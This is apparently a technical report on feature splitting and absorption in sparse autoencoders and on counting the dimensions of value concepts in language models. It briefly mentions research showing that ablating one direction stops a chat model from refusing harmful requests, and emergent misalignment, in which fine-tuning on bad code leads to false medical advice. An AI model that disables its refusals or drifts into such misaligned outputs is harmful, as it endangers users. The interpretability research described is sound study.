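# Feature splitting in sparse autoencoders and the dimensionality of value concepts in language models

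## What it means to count the dimensions of a concept

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train to break the internal state of a language model into recognisable parts. Where a smaller autoencoder has one unit that responds to a broad idea, such as threatening language, a larger one trained on the same model often has several units that respond to narrower ideas. Researchers call this feature splitting. It bears on the wider question of how many dimensions a language model uses for a concept such as harm, deception or moral wrongness. Researchers usually answer "few", but they have reached that answer by at least four procedures that count different things, so one paper's finding does not confirm another's.

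### Activations, directions and rank

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it produces a list of numbers for each token, called an activation. The list has 2,048 entries in OLMo-2 1B and 4,096 in OLMo-2 7B, two open models that Reblitz-Richardson examined in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026). An activation can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one dimension per entry.

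A direction is an arrow of length one in the same space. The projection of an activation onto a direction is a single number, the sum of their entry-by-entry products. A concept lies on a direction if the projection is high for texts that have the concept and low for texts that lack it. One activation can have high projections onto many directions at once. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of "tallness", "symmetry", "peak" and perhaps even "Matterhorn".

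Researchers commonly find such a direction in one of two ways. The difference in means is the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it. A probe is a simple classifier trained on labelled activations, and its weights give a direction. Both methods need a contrast set, the texts without the concept, and changing that set changes the direction they give.

Two directions that are not parallel span a plane, so their rank is two. Adding a third direction leaves the rank at two if it lies in the plane, but raises it to three if it points even slightly out of the plane. Exact rank is therefore sensitive to noise, and 50 directions measured with noise in a space of 4,096 dimensions will nearly always have rank 50. Anyone who reports a much smaller number has chosen how large a deviation to ignore.

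### The linear representation hypothesis and superposition

Nothing guarantees that a model stores its concepts along directions. The claim that it does so is the linear representation hypothesis, and Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, gave it the form that most later work uses. In their account an activation is a weighted sum,

$$x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2 + \dots$$

where $W_1$ is the direction of the first concept and $x_1$ measures how strongly the text has it. The route from the text to $x_1$ may be as complicated as you like; only the last step, from $x_1$ to the activation, is linear. Their argument for expecting this is that a neural network consists mostly of linear operations, so the next layer can pick up a concept on a direction in a single step.

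In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) separate a strong version of the hypothesis, on which all concepts lie on directions, from a weak one, on which some do. The strong version is false because some models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions. The weak version is close to unfalsifiable because any counterexample can count as an exception. They propose dropping the general question and testing one claim at a time, with the model, layer, concept and dataset all fixed. An experiment on a model that plays the board game Othello shows why the concept must be specified. Probes that had to tell white stones from black ones were right 62 to 75% of the time, while probes on the same model that had to tell "my stone" from "your stone" reached 99%.

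The second idea is superposition. A space of 2,048 dimensions can hold at most 2,048 directions at right angles to each other, and a language model presumably needs many more concepts than that. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks on artificial data and found that, when each feature is rarely present, a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap a little. The overlap causes interference, so when one concept is present, those with overlapping directions look faintly present too.

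Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest case, two features in one dimension. The first pushes the activation to +1 and the second to −1. When only one is present, the sign shows which. When both are present, they cancel and neither can be detected. If each feature independently appears in one text out of 100, both appear together in one text out of 10,000. A decoder that treats positive and negative values separately does very well here, while a linear decoder can never explain more than half the variance of either feature.

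For larger spaces, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) proved in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* how many dimensions are enough to store features, even when they are read out linearly. That number grows with the square of the number of features active at once, but only with the logarithm of the number stored. So the number of features a layer can hold grows exponentially with its dimensions, provided that few are active together.

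Under superposition, unrelated directions often overlap slightly, so a measured overlap means little without a null baseline, the value that unrelated directions would give. The usual measure of overlap is the cosine, which is 1 for directions that point the same way and 0 for directions at right angles. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) gives a chance cosine of 0.012 for two unrelated directions in the 7B model OLMo-3. For random directions that share the uneven spread of real activations, the 95th percentile is 0.070. A cosine of 0.2 would be well above both values, even though it looks small.

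### Value concepts, and why people count their dimensions

In this report, a value concept is the model's representation of a concept such as danger, deception, bias, fairness or moral wrongness. The term implies nothing about the model's goals or behavior. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found units for deception, bias and dangerous content inside Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. They warn against reading much into the mere existence of these units, since knowing about lies is different from lying.

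There is also no agreed list of the parts of a value concept. Moral Foundations Theory, from psychology, divides morality into six foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. A researcher who trains one probe for each foundation can find at most six directions, even if the model represents more. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same theory and leaves open how the geometry it reports would map onto a rival such as the Theory of Dyadic Morality.

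Most of the interest in counting a concept's dimensions comes from AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act on human values. In *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in LLM Embeddings* (2023), the research organisation FAR AI cited alignment as its motive for seeking a few dimensions that would represent a model's understanding of pleasure and pain. Beren Millidge argues in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024) that values are "relatively computationally simple" and that models learn them almost automatically from ordinary text. A small dimension count appears to support this claim.

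The LessWrong post *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* uses a known bound on how many demonstrations a learner needs to infer someone's goals. It calculates that values with 10 dimensions need about 200 times fewer demonstrations than values with 1,000, though it expresses confidence only in the direction of the argument, not in the numbers. One commenter cited emergent misalignment as further evidence. In emergent misalignment, a model trained to write bad code also begins to give false medical advice and support Hitler. Often one or a few directions control the whole change, and the commenter took this as a sign that a tiny subspace underlies the model's understanding of morality.

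Another commenter objected that models probably have only one or a few directions for "elephant" as well, yet nobody could convey the concept of an elephant to an alien with a single number. The direction works because the rest of the model already encodes information about elephants. This seems right, and the first commenter largely conceded it: the model's understanding of goodness is in the weights that the direction acts on. A small count therefore shows how compactly a model represents the result of a judgment, but not how much data the model needed to learn to make it.

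A model can also understand what people value without being motivated to act on it. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, another forum post, argues that AIs' confusion about what their supervisors want is not among the main obstacles to alignment. If so, alignment could still be hard even if values are easy to learn. The number of dimensions still matters for narrower, practical questions, such as whether a monitor that measures only one direction will miss some kinds of harm.

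### Four things that papers count

The first way to count a concept's dimensions is to count the latents that respond to it. A latent is one unit of a sparse autoencoder, together with its direction; many papers call it a feature. The autoencoder rebuilds each activation from a few directions in a large dictionary, which has one entry per latent. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, and fewer than 300 were active on an average token. The researcher chooses the dictionary size, but *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) gives a reason to hope that the count is not arbitrary. If activations are sparse sums of a fixed set of directions, in rich enough combinations, then any other dictionary that efficiently trades its size against the number of entries used per text must use at least twice as many entries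 for some texts. This result does not establish whether autoencoders find the fixed set in practice.

The second way to count dimensions uses principal components, the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, in order of importance. The count is the number of components needed to reach a chosen share of the variance. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for each of 55 kinds of harm, from racial hate to employment scams. They found that one component covered 95% of the variance among the 55 probe directions at every layer except the second-to-last, and they call the subspace "strikingly low-rank".

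Another way to count is by erasure rank, the number of dimensions that must be removed from the activations before a specified kind of classifier can no longer predict the concept. For each kind of harm, Shah and colleagues removed only the direction their probe had used and trained a new probe on what remained. The new probe was also highly accurate. They suggest that the remaining information may be nonlinear. But the new probe was also linear, so the more natural reading is that linear traces of the harm remained, either because the harm has several directions or because the first probe had not found the best one to remove. Methods designed for erasure choose the direction more carefully.

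The last count is the number of directions that change the model's behaviour when someone alters them. The other three measure what an observer can read from an activation, and Lee and colleagues insist that this is a separate claim from what the model uses. Arditi and colleagues had shown that removing one direction stops a chat model from refusing harmful requests. To test what refusal depends on, Reblitz-Richardson used difference in means on three collections of moral texts to build a rank-three moral subspace in OLMo-3. The experiment then copied increasingly wide slices of this subspace from one request into a matched one and measured how far the model's response moved. Moral judgment drew on more of the subspace as the slice widened, while refusal levelled off at the effect of a single harm direction. The same subspace therefore gives different counts for two behaviours in OLMo-3,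 a result that rests on 42 pairs of requests. The pattern does not hold in every model, since refusal in Llama did draw on broader moral content.

### Eleven kinds of harm

Real activations are messy enough that a disagreement between two instruments is hard to trace. An artificial case with a known answer makes it easier. Suppose there are eleven kinds of harmful text (threats, fraud and so on), and that every text of kind $i$ has exactly the activation

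$$p + q_i, \qquad i = 1, \dots, 11.$$

The vector $p$ has length 1, is the same for all eleven, and represents what harmful texts have in common. Each $q_i$ has length 0.5 and marks one kind. The $q_i$ are at right angles to $p$ and to each other. Harmless text, the contrast set, is at the origin.

By Pythagoras, each harmful activation has squared length $1 + 0.25 = 1.25$. For two different kinds the product is

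$$(p + q_i)\cdot(p + q_j) = p \cdot p = 1,$$

because every other term multiplies two vectors at right angles. The cosine is this product divided by the two lengths, $1/(\sqrt{1.25}\,\sqrt{1.25}) = 1/1.25 = 0.8$, an angle of about 37 degrees. Any two kinds of harm lie about 0.71 apart, while each lies about 1.12 from harmless text. The sections that follow measure this same family, each with its own instrument.

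Unlike any real model, the construction has no noise and no variation within a kind. It also makes the shared part large relative to the private part. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a refusal direction for each of eleven categories of refusal and found typical cosines of 0.4 to 0.6, with several pairs close to right angles. If the private part has length $r$ instead of 0.5, the cosine is $1/(1 + r^2)$, so a cosine of 0.5 corresponds to a private part as long as the shared one. Real models do seem to combine shared and private parts, since the same study describes a shared core of refusal latents plus others specific to a category.

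Reblitz-Richardson found a mean cosine of about 0.26 between the directions for the six moral foundations, which would make the private part 1.7 times as long as the shared one. The mean for a matched set of non-moral concepts was 0.013, so the shared part is small but not due to chance. Noise may explain part of the gap between 0.26 and 0.8, since each probe was trained on only 64 sentences in 2,048 dimensions, and independent errors in two directions pull their cosine towards zero.

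### Whether it is harmful, and which harm it is

For a text in this family, the binary question is whether it is harmful, and the question of kind is which of the eleven harms it contains.

Projection onto $p$ gives 1 for every harmful text and 0 for harmless text, so it separates the two but can't distinguish among the eleven kinds of harm. Projection onto the direction of $q_3$ gives 0.5 for the third kind and 0 for everything else, so a score of 0 doesn't show whether a text is harmless or harmful in some other way. A claim that "harm is one-dimensional" could be true of the binary label and false of the label for kind of harm, in the same model and at the same layer.

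Reblitz-Richardson's work on moral knowledge depends on this distinction. Earlier papers in the series trained one probe to separate moral from neutral text, which cannot show whether the model represents betrayal and cruelty differently. Training six probes, one for each moral foundation, makes it possible to check by comparing their directions. If the directions all coincide, with cosines near 1, the model has a single detector of moral relevance, a pattern the paper calls collapse. Cosines near 0 would mean the directions are unrelated, or isolation. The measured cosines lie in between, as they do for the eleven harms, which the paper calls integration.

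Shah and colleagues trained each of their 55 probes to separate one kind of harm from harmless prompts, so the probes don't directly test how the model distinguishes one kind of harm from another. Whatever all harmful prompts share helps every probe, so it can appear in all 55 directions. The single dominant component among those directions is good evidence that harmful text differs from ordinary text in much the same way each time, but weak evidence that the model represents only one concept of harm.

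The six moral probes also used neutral text as their contrast, and their component count was five, the maximum for six directions after subtracting their average. This subtraction removes the part that the directions share. Shah and colleagues left that part in when they decomposed their directions.

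## Why a larger dictionary splits a feature

A researcher chooses how many latents a sparse autoencoder will have before training it. That choice also determines how many latents respond to the eleven kinds of harm, which is one if there is room for only one and eleven if there is room for eleven or more. This follows from the loss, the quantity that training minimizes.

### From an activation to latents and back

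The autoencoder takes one activation $x$ at a time. Its first half, the encoder, holds a vector $e_i$ and a number $b_i$ for each latent $i$, and computes how active that latent is:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + b_i).$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone, so a latent can be exactly off. The second half, the decoder, holds the latent's dictionary direction $d_i$. It rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of these directions plus a constant vector $c$:

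$$\hat{x} = c + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i.$$

Training adjusts all of these numbers to minimise the loss, averaged over many tokens:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|.$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 sparsity penalty, and $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between lower error and less activity. Without the factor $\|d_i\|$, halving every $f_i$ and doubling every $d_i$ would halve the penalty and leave the reconstruction unchanged. Templeton and colleagues used this loss on Claude 3 Sonnet with $\lambda = 5$. Their dictionaries explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations, so the latents may leave up to 35% unexplained.

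The penalty measures total activity, while researchers mostly care about the number of latents active on a token, called L0. Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep only the most active latents, up to a number the researcher sets. Neither version's loss includes a term for whether a latent matches a concept the model uses.

### Eleven narrow latents or one general latent

A text with harm of kind $i$ has the activation $p + q_i$. The shared part $p$ has length 1, each private part $q_i$ has length 0.5, and all of these vectors are at right angles to each other. Harmless text has an activation of zero, so $c$ and the $b_i$ can be zero.

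A person would probably write down a dictionary of twelve latents, with a general one for harm along $p$ and a specific one along each $q_i$. On a text about fraud, the general latent is active at 1 and the fraud latent at 0.5. These two latents give an exact reconstruction, and their activations have an L1 norm of $1 + 0.5 = 1.5$.

If we remove the general latent and point each specific latent along $p + q_i$, a single latent, active at $\sqrt{1.25} \approx 1.118$, reconstructs the fraud text exactly. The penalty falls by a quarter, and the dictionary needs one fewer latent. The encoder can still detect fraud from $q_i$ alone, while the decoder outputs both $p$ and $q_i$.

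Narrow latents have a lower sparsity penalty for a private part of any length $r$, not just 0.5. A general latent and a private one have a total activation of $1 + r$, while a single narrow latent has an activation of $\sqrt{1 + r^2}$, which is smaller because the hypotenuse of a right triangle is shorter than the other two sides combined. With $r = 1$, which corresponds to the cosines of about 0.5 among refusal directions, the two values are 2 and 1.41. The eleven narrow latents give the lowest loss at every penalty weight $\lambda$ low enough for the autoencoder to represent these harms at all.

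The general "harm" latent returns when the dictionary has too few latents. If there is only one, its best direction is the average of the eleven activations, which is $p$ plus one eleventh of each $q_i$. This average is about 9 degrees from $p$, so the latent roughly represents "harm". Dictionaries of intermediate size divide the eleven kinds into groups, with one latent for each group.

| Dictionary | Latents | Active per harmful text | L1 per harmful text | Squared error |
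|---|---|---|---|---|
| One general latent | 1 | 1 | 1.01 | 0.227 |
| Three narrow latents, one for the other eight kinds | 4 | 1 | 1.04 | 0.159 |
| Eleven narrow latents | 11 | 1 | 1.12 | 0 |
| General latent plus eleven specific ones | 12 | 2 | 1.50 | 0 |

Any penalty shrinks the activations slightly, which the table ignores. With $m$ latents the squared error is $0.25(11 - m)/11$ however the kinds are grouped, and no other choice of $m$ directions gives a smaller error. The extra latents therefore improve reconstruction, even though the model activations they describe never change.

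The same model can have 1, 4 or 11 latents for harm, depending on the dictionary's size. At the largest size, each narrow latent still has a cosine of 0.89 with the shared direction $p$, but no latent represents $p$ on its own. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example, in which a "punctuation mark" latent splits into latents for commas, periods and question marks, and the general direction remains only as a component of each.

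### Splitting in trained models

Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic first reported feature splitting in 2023, in *Towards Monosemanticity*, a study of a small one-layer language model. One of their latents responded to base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. In a larger dictionary, separate latents responded to digits in base64, letters in base64, and base64 that encodes ordinary ASCII text. Other splits looked less informative, such as dozens of latents for the letter "P" in different contexts.

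Templeton and colleagues also saw feature splitting in a production model. A "San Francisco" latent in their dictionary of about 1 million latents split into two in the dictionary of 4 million and eleven in the dictionary of 34 million. They identified the later latents by their meaning and by how closely their directions matched the original's.

Many latents in the larger dictionaries were dead, meaning they never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens. The dead share was 2%, 35% and 65% at the three sizes, which leaves roughly 1.0, 2.7 and 12 million live latents. The count for San Francisco (1, 2, 11) thus grew almost in proportion to the number of live latents. This is one hand-picked example, so the match may be luck, but we would expect it if the count depended mainly on how many latents were available.

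Larger dictionaries also contain latents for concepts that smaller ones missed. Near the San Francisco latents, Templeton and colleagues found a group for earthquakes with no counterpart in the smallest dictionary. Whether a concept had its own latent depended largely on how often it appeared in the training text. A concept became more likely than not to have one once its frequency passed a level slightly below one over the number of live latents. By that rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs about a billion live latents to get its own. A kind of harm could therefore lack a latent simply because it rarely appears in the training text.

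### Feature absorption

A dictionary with four latents for the eleven harms can contain an odd one that responds to every harm except threats, fraud and blackmail. Latents like this also occur in real models. Bussmann and colleagues trained dictionaries on a four-layer language model trained on children's stories. In the dictionary with 300 latents, one latent responded to female words, including "she", "girl" and the names "Sue" and "Lily". In the dictionary with 1,000 latents, one latent still responded to female words but not to "Lily", which had its own latent.

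Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this feature absorption. In ordinary splitting, narrower latents replace the broad one and divide its cases in a way that is easy to describe. For example, one dictionary had a latent for words starting with a capital "L" and another for words starting with a lowercase "l". In absorption, the broad latent remains and still appears to track the broad concept, but it fails to activate in some cases that narrower latents now cover. The texts that activate it most strongly don't reveal these gaps, so a researcher has to look for texts that should activate it but don't.

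Chanin and colleagues looked for tokens on which a latent should fire but doesn't. They used a spelling task, in which the right answer is known for every token. For each letter, they trained a probe on activations of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, to detect tokens that start with that letter. They then matched each probe to the most similar latent in public dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. None of the dictionaries identified first letters as well as the probes did.

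One latent seemed to mean "starts with S". Its F1 score, which combines the share of its detections that were correct with the share of true cases it detected, was 0.81 out of 1. But it stayed off for the word "short", which the model can spell, and a latent for "short" was active instead. That latent's direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the first latent's, but it was about five times as active, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S". Switching it off sharply lowered the model's preference for the letter S, but made no significant difference if the researchers first removed the latent's component along the probe. This is good evidence that the "short" latent carried the spelling information for that word.

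Their explanation is the same as for the eleven harms. Suppose feature 2 occurs only when feature 1 does, as "short" occurs only with "starts with S", and each has length 1. The latent for feature 2 can include a share $\delta$ of feature 1's direction, while the latent for feature 1 becomes less active by the same share whenever feature 2 is present. The reconstruction is perfect for every $\delta$ from 0 to 1. On texts with both features, total activity falls from 2 at $\delta = 0$ to 1 at $\delta = 1$, where the latent for feature 1 is off.

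Part of that fall occurs because the proof omits the length of the dictionary directions from the penalty. With the factor $\|d_i\|$ included, the penalty falls only from 2 to 1.41, so it still pushes in the same direction, but less strongly.

Absorption can occur even when the hierarchy is imperfect. In one artificial dataset, Chanin and colleagues let the narrow feature appear without the broad one 5% of the time. The broad latent then had an activation of 0.67 when both features were present, compared with 1.00 when the broad feature was alone, which they call partial absorption. This matters for value concepts because few of them form strict hierarchies. For example, a threat is usually harmful, but one made in a stage play may not be.

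To measure how common absorption is, they took the tokens that a probe classified correctly and counted those on which every latent for that letter was off while some other latent clearly supplied the spelling. The mean rate rose with dictionary size and sparsity, and Shi and colleagues report that it reached about 0.35 in some dictionaries. Absorption occurred in all of the hundreds of dictionaries tested.

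The rates deserve some caution because they depend on thresholds that the researchers set by inspecting the data, have no estimate of false positives, and cover only spelling. They could also be too low, because the method misses cases in which several latents share the absorbed feature or the broad latent remains weakly active.

*SAEBench* (2025), a broader benchmark of more than 200 sparse autoencoder dictionaries on two models, has similar results for dictionary size. Going from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents improved reconstruction in every design but worsened absorption in all except one, which was built specifically to preserve general latents.

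Absorption makes value latents harder to count than splitting does. A researcher who finds a convincing "deception" latent in a large dictionary may count only that one and miss several narrower latents that fire on the cases of deception where it doesn't.

### Which latents an optimal dictionary can keep

These arguments compare particular dictionaries. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derives a condition that every optimal dictionary must meet. It is easiest to state for two latents, A and B. Take every text on which A is off, and record B's activity on a scale where −1 means off and 0 means B's average:

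$$\tilde f_B = \frac{f_B}{\text{mean}(f_B)} - 1.$$

If the dictionary is optimal, then

$$-\cos(d_A, d_B) \in \big[\min \tilde f_B,\ \max \tilde f_B\big],$$

where the minimum and maximum run over the texts on which A is off. The same must hold with A and B exchanged. With more than two latents, each text gives a point with one coordinate per latent, and the interval becomes the convex hull of these points, the smallest region without dents that contains them all. If the condition fails, some small change to the activities lowers the loss.

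Let A be the general harm latent and B the specific fraud latent. When A is off, the text is harmless, so B is also off and $\tilde f_B$ is always −1. The interval is then a single point, and the condition requires a cosine of exactly 1. But the two directions are at right angles, so their cosine is 0 and the pair cannot be part of an optimal dictionary. The same holds for any latent that is active only when another is. In Dorrell's example, an optimal dictionary cannot contain both a "labrador" latent and a "dog" latent that covers labradors.

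The narrow latents pass the test. The fraud and threat latents have a cosine of 0.8. On texts without fraud, the threat latent ranges from −1, when the text is harmless and the latent is off, to far above its average, when the text contains a threat. The value −0.8 lies inside this interval. The same calculation also succeeds with all eleven latents. Absorption passes for a similar reason, because it turns "dog" into "dog, but not a labrador", so the "dog" and "labrador" latents are never active together.

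Dorrell tested the condition on a dictionary for GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, and found no violation in 14 million pairs of latents. Violations appeared when the same dictionary processed text unlike its training data, such as French Wikipedia or computer code, and they tended to be hierarchical. If a study of harm or ethics applies a dictionary trained on general text to specialised prompts, the change of dataset could explain why a general latent and a specific one seem to be active together.

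A dictionary can pass the condition without being optimal, and a real encoder may not reach the ideal solution that the theory describes. Still, the theory shows that the absence of a general harm latent from a large dictionary is no evidence that the model lacks a general representation of harm. The loss rules out such a latent even when the shared part $p$ is present by construction.

### Does splitting ever stop?

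With the eleven harms, splitting stops at eleven latents. Dorrell shows that when a dictionary's size is unlimited, the best dictionary needs one latent for each distinct straight line running outward from the constant vector $c$ to the activations, except for activations so close to $c$ that representing them isn't worth the penalty. The eleven kinds of harm lie on eleven such lines.

Real texts about fraud differ from one another, so their activations lie on different lines. If the dictionary can be arbitrarily large, the best one has a latent for each text. Raising $\lambda$ widens the zone around $c$ in which activations get no latent, but it doesn't make activations outside that zone share one.

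An experiment by Makelov and colleagues, described by Shi and colleagues, suggests that a feature can split into many latents even when it has no finer structure. The data came from two round clouds of points in 100 dimensions, so there were two features by design. Yet a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower loss than the best dictionary of two for every penalty weight up to about 7.

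However, in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) found a case in which the number of features levels off. They trained small networks with 64 hidden neurons on three sparse parity tasks. In each task, the network had to determine whether the number of ones among four particular bits was odd or even. This setup limits how many features could be meaningful. They then trained autoencoders with between 32 and 1,024 latents on these networks. With a penalty weight of 0.1 or more, the number of features stopped growing as the dictionary grew. With a weight of 0.01, it kept growing at every size they tried, which they attribute to splitting. A weight of 10 suppressed the features altogether.

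They compare the problem to measuring a coastline, where a shorter ruler gives a longer length. They say that with adequate regularisation, the count reflects the network's own structure. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't contradict Dorrell's limit, which concerns ideal dictionaries of unlimited size. The threshold of 0.1 also can't be carried over to a language model, because the right weight depends on the scale of the activations and the details of the loss.

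Their count differs from a plain count of latents as well. They computed each latent's share $s_i$ of all activity, took the entropy of these shares, and reported

$$F = e^{H}, \qquad H = -\sum_i s_i \ln s_i,$$

which they call the number of effective features. If $n$ latents are equally active, $F = n$, and rare latents add little. In one layer of the language model Pythia-70M, about 21,000 latents were active at some point but the effective number was 5,600.

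Suppose the eleven harms are equally common. The eleven narrow latents then give $F = 11$. In the dictionary with a general latent, that latent has two thirds of the activity and the specific ones share the rest, which gives $F \approx 4.2$. Both dictionaries reconstruct the same activations exactly, so even a count that has stopped growing depends on how the dictionary divides activity among its latents. Bereska and colleagues therefore recommend comparing networks under identical settings rather than reading much into the absolute numbers.

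### When a split is worth its cost

The L1 penalty charges for activity but not for the size of the dictionary. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose charging for both. They imagine sending an activation to a friend who already has the dictionary, and count the bits in the message. For each active latent, the message must name the latent and give its strength. With $D$ latents in the dictionary and $B$ bits for each strength, the length is at most about

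$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D).$$

A larger dictionary usually lowers L0 but requires more bits to name each active latent, so an intermediate size gives the shortest description. A dictionary for GPT-2 with 25,000 latents, of which 65 are active on a token, needs about 1,405 bits. Sending all 768 entries of the activation directly takes 5,376 bits. At the other extreme, a dictionary with one latent for every possible sequence of 128 tokens would need about 2,000 bits by this formula. The paper gives 13,993, apparently because it multiplies two terms that the formula adds, but by either figure both extremes need more bits than the 25,000-latent dictionary.

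Ayonrinde and colleagues consider two features that can occur separately or together, and ask whether to split off the combination into its own latent. This third latent always lowers L0, because texts with both features then use one latent instead of two, but it doesn't always shorten the message. Suppose each feature appears in 10% of texts. If the features are independent, they coincide in 1% of texts, and saying which latents are on takes an average of 0.938 bits without the third latent and 0.954 with it, so the split isn't worth making. If they coincide in 5% of texts, the split is worth making because it reduces the average from 0.938 bits to 0.859.

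This criterion is attractive for a concept such as "racist joke", where racism and humour mostly occur apart, but it helps less with hierarchies. If fraud always comes with harm, a dictionary with a fraud latent can also have either a latent for all harm or one for harm other than fraud. The second option, which is absorption, gives a shorter message whenever fewer than half of all texts are harmful, because recording whether a latent is on takes fewer bits the further its frequency falls below one half. For the eleven harms, too, the eleven narrow latents give a shorter description length than the twelve-latent dictionary.

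Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest a different decoder for such cases, in which a specific latent can be active only if its general latent is. For a single pair of concepts, encoding both latents would then take fewer bits.

### Setting the sparsity wrongly

Researchers must choose both the dictionary size and L0, which they set either directly or through $\lambda$. They have usually treated L0 as a matter of taste, with lower values giving cleaner latents and higher values giving better reconstruction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that L0 has a correct value, and that using a different one changes what the latents represent.

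In one experiment, autoencoders with 50 latents were trained on artificial activations built from 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average. At an L0 of 11, the autoencoder recovered the features exactly. At an L0 of 18, some latents mixed several features, though many were still correct. At an L0 of 5, every latent was wrong, each containing pieces of other features. If two features tended to occur together, the latent for one picked up some of the other's direction, and if they tended to occur apart, it picked up some of the reverse of that direction.

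At an L0 of 5, the wrong dictionary also had a lower squared error (2.73) than a dictionary with the true features (4.88), so a researcher choosing between them by reconstruction error would discard the correct one. When too few latents can be active per text, a latent that includes a little of the features that usually occur with its own compensates for the latents that have to stay off. Raising L0 to 11 later in training did not fully correct the dictionary.

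Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that, in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, latents predicted labelled concepts best at an L0 of around 200, averaged over more than 100 tasks. Many public dictionaries have an L0 below 100. However, the best L0 may depend on the concept, since first-letter latents were cleanest at an L0 of 25 to 100 in the earlier spelling experiments.

For value concepts, an L0 that is too low affects the directions of the latents as well as their number. A fraud latent could include part of the direction for money only because fraud and money often appear together in the training text. Two harm latents could likewise have a high cosine because the harms often occur together in the data, even if the model represents them separately. The cosine of 0.8 among the eleven narrow latents comes from a component that the activations share, but in a trained dictionary we can't tell from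 the cosine alone whether the activations share a component or the latents mix features that occur together.

Different latents may also need different L0 values. In one layer of Gemma-2-2B, some latents seemed purer at an L0 of 750 than at 200, while others seemed more mixed. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that 750 was too low for some latents and too high for others.

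## Whether split latents are separate units

The number of latents for a concept is informative about the concept only if each latent is a unit in its own right. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, set out three requirements for such units, which they call canonical. The list of units must be unique, with no equally good alternative; complete, leaving out nothing the model represents; and atomic, with no unit that breaks down into smaller ones. They devised one test of completeness and another of atomicity.

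### Moving latents between dictionaries

Stitching tests whether a smaller dictionary is complete by adding a latent from a larger dictionary trained on the same activations. The latent keeps its encoder and its direction, so the smaller dictionary's reconstruction gains one more term, $f_j(x)\,d_j$. If the squared error falls, the latent adds information that the smaller dictionary lacked, whereas a rise means the smaller dictionary already had that information and the reconstruction now includes it twice.

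Trying every combination would take too long, so the researchers sort latents by direction. A latent in the larger dictionary is "novel" if its cosine similarity with every direction in the smaller dictionary is at most 0.7. Otherwise, it is a "reconstruction" latent. In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask checked this rule on two dictionaries for GPT-2 small by adding each of the larger one's 1,536 latents to the smaller one, which has 768.

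| Latents in the larger dictionary | Number | Error falls | Error rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel | 657 | 628 | 29 |
| Reconstruction | 879 | 281 | 598 |

In this pair, 43% of the larger dictionary's latents were novel. Bussmann and Leask give a general figure of about 35%, with the other 65% being copies or finer versions of latents the smaller dictionary already had. Adding all 657 novel latents to the smaller dictionary cut its error by almost 10%. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", and its closest counterpart, which responds to "suggest", "note" and "report", has a cosine similarity of only 0.35 with it. On texts containing "make sure", the smaller dictionary's error rose by 0.59, twice as much as the larger one's.

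Leask and colleagues describe their cosine similarity threshold of 0.7 as somewhat arbitrary, but a simple case gives nearly the same value. Suppose one latent in the smaller dictionary reconstructs an activation $x$ as well as it can, at an angle $\theta$ to it. The squared error is $\|x\|^2 \sin^2\theta$. Now add a latent that would reconstruct $x$ exactly on its own. The sum overshoots by the first latent's contribution, so the squared error becomes $\|x\|^2\cos^2\theta$. The second latent therefore reduces the error only if $\cos\theta$ is below $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.707. Real dictionaries have many latents active at once. Leask and colleagues used a threshold of 0.4 for two dictionaries on Gemma-2-2B.

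Each of the eleven narrow harm latents has a cosine similarity of 0.90 with the single general latent of the smallest dictionary, so all eleven are reconstruction latents, not novel ones. Adding the fraud latent to the one-latent dictionary raises the squared error on fraud texts from 0.227 to 1.02, while replacing the general latent with all eleven lowers the error to zero. Leask and colleagues do the same kind of replacement in real dictionaries. They link latents whose cosine similarity exceeds the threshold, then swap each linked group as a whole.

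A family whose members are less similar is harder to classify. The six moral foundations in Reblitz-Richardson's experiment had a mean cosine of about 0.26 with each other, which would give each a cosine of about 0.62 with their average. If a small dictionary had one latent for the average and a large one had a latent for each foundation, the six would count as novel latents at a threshold of 0.7 and as reconstruction latents at 0.4. The choice of threshold could therefore determine whether the split counts as six discoveries or as one concept in more detail.

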